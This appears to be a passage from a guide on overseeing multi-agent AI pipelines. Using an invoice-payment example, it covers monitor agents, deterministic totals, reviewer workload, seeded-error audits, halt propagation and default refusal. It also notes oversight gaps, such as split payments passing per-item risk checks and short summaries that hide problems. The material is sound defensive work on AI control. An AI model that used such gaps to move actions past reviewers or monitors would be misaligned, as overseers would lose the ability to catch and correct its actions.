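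The building firm could let its lead see all proposed payments and hold any of them, but not create or release payments. The lead could then delay a good payment but not send a bad one. However, the lead that Srinivasan and colleagues tested could fix problems itself, and much of its benefit on the sepsis task came from those fixes. A lead that can only hold work might do less well because it depends on another agent to make corrections.

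An ordinary program that totals the payments in the queue works well alongside the lead. It won't detect a strange-looking invoice, but it will add correctly every time, and another agent's arguments can't change the result. IMDA generally prefers software-enforced controls to written instructions for a model, particularly for risky actions. If either the lead or the program stops working, the queue should hold all payments.

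### Human reviewers

Human reviewers can stop a pipeline that has gone wrong in a way nobody planned for, but they read slowly. Suppose the building firm's agents propose 400 payments a day and a careful check takes three minutes. Checking every payment would take 20 hours, while one reviewer working eight hours without breaks has 72 seconds for each.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a workload limit for each reviewer and monitoring signs of overload, such as how long items have been in the queue and how long reviewers spend on each decision. When the work exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. These measures can cause some delay, which an operator may resist because speed was the reason for using agents.

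The usual compromise is to send people only the risky decisions. Dayos, a company whose agent handles its own IT requests, sorts them by how serious a mistake would be, whether it could be undone and whether a person could realistically check it. IMDA reports that the agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The agent needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and doesn't touch the remaining 10%. At the building firm, the same proportions would leave 160 payments for people to check, which would take eight hours. But sorting payments one at a time is also a local check. A payment of 9,000 is under the limit, so both scaffolding invoices could be sorted into the low-risk group and no person would see either.

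What reviewers see matters as much as how many decisions they get. IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear and stating the risk, because long logs are hard to digest. This is sensible, but a short summary also led the building firm's manager to believe that all was well. The firm can avoid this by having software write the request from the payment queue: "S-417, two payments, 18,000 in total, no sign-off." It also helps to have people check the evidence before agents summarise it. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos about the source of clients' wealth. Staff check the income and financial documents after the agents have assessed them, and also review the final memo.

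#### Measuring whether reviewers catch anything

A reviewer who approves everything may be careless, or the agents may be doing well. IMDA treats a low rejection rate and very quick decisions as warning signs, but operators can't use either to tell which is the case. They can find out by seeding errors, which means slipping known mistakes into the queue, with a safeguard that keeps them from ever taking effect, and counting how many the reviewers find.

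Suppose reviewers reject 1% of real payments, are right each time, and find 20 of 40 seeded errors. If real errors are about as hard to find as seeded ones, then about 2% of payments are wrong and reviewers miss half of them. With only 40 seeds, the true error rate could plausibly be from 1.5% to 3%.

Seeded errors have to resemble the failures that worry the operator. Reviewers who catch every misplaced decimal point may still miss a payment split between two folders. Reid and colleagues also suggest using real past cases. Experts first take as long as they need to establish the right answer, and reviewers then judge the same case under their normal workload. Comparing the reviewers' answers with the experts' shows how much the workload reduces accuracy.

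Reconstruction tests check whether reviewers understand the pipeline as a whole. Reviewers explain what happened in a finished run, why, on what evidence and where somebody could have intervened. The operator measures how accurate they are, how long they take, which handoffs they miss and how confident they feel. The building firm's manager would fail this test on any day of the month because the orchestrator's message doesn't contain the payments, so the firm could discover the gap in its oversight without waiting for a breach.

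#### The power to halt

A reviewer who notices a problem needs a way to act on it. The options Reid and colleagues list are stopping an agent, pausing the whole workflow, removing tool access, undoing queued actions and switching to manual work. A stop command also has to reach every subagent. If the building firm's manager shuts down the orchestrator after the first payment, the south agent may still make the second. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator pass the shutdown on, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal fails.

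IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when no reviewer is available. For the building firm, this means some suppliers will wait until Monday. For a pipeline that keeps a phone network running, waiting could be more dangerous than acting, so the operator may need a safe fallback that requires no approval.

### Using one agent instead

Before adding monitors to a pipeline, an operator can ask whether the job needs several agents. Reid and colleagues suggest first considering a fixed sequence of steps that uses a model only where the task requires one. The building firm's invoices would probably fit in one agent's context, where both payments of 9,000 would appear together. The agent might still fail to add them up, but nobody would have to design a form or register to bring them together.

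The main argument for splitting the job is that it limits each agent's access. IMDA warns against a single all-powerful agent and prefers several with narrow permissions, so that a mistake by one does less damage. This is a weak reason to split two folders of invoices between agents, since the same accounts department probably reads both. It is much stronger when one folder holds medical records and the other holds payments.

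Some jobs also need a team of agents because of their length or deadline, and the operator should count monitoring as part of the cost. Anthropic's estimate of the extra tokens a pipeline uses does not include a monitor that rereads the trace, or the wages of a person who checks 160 payments a day.
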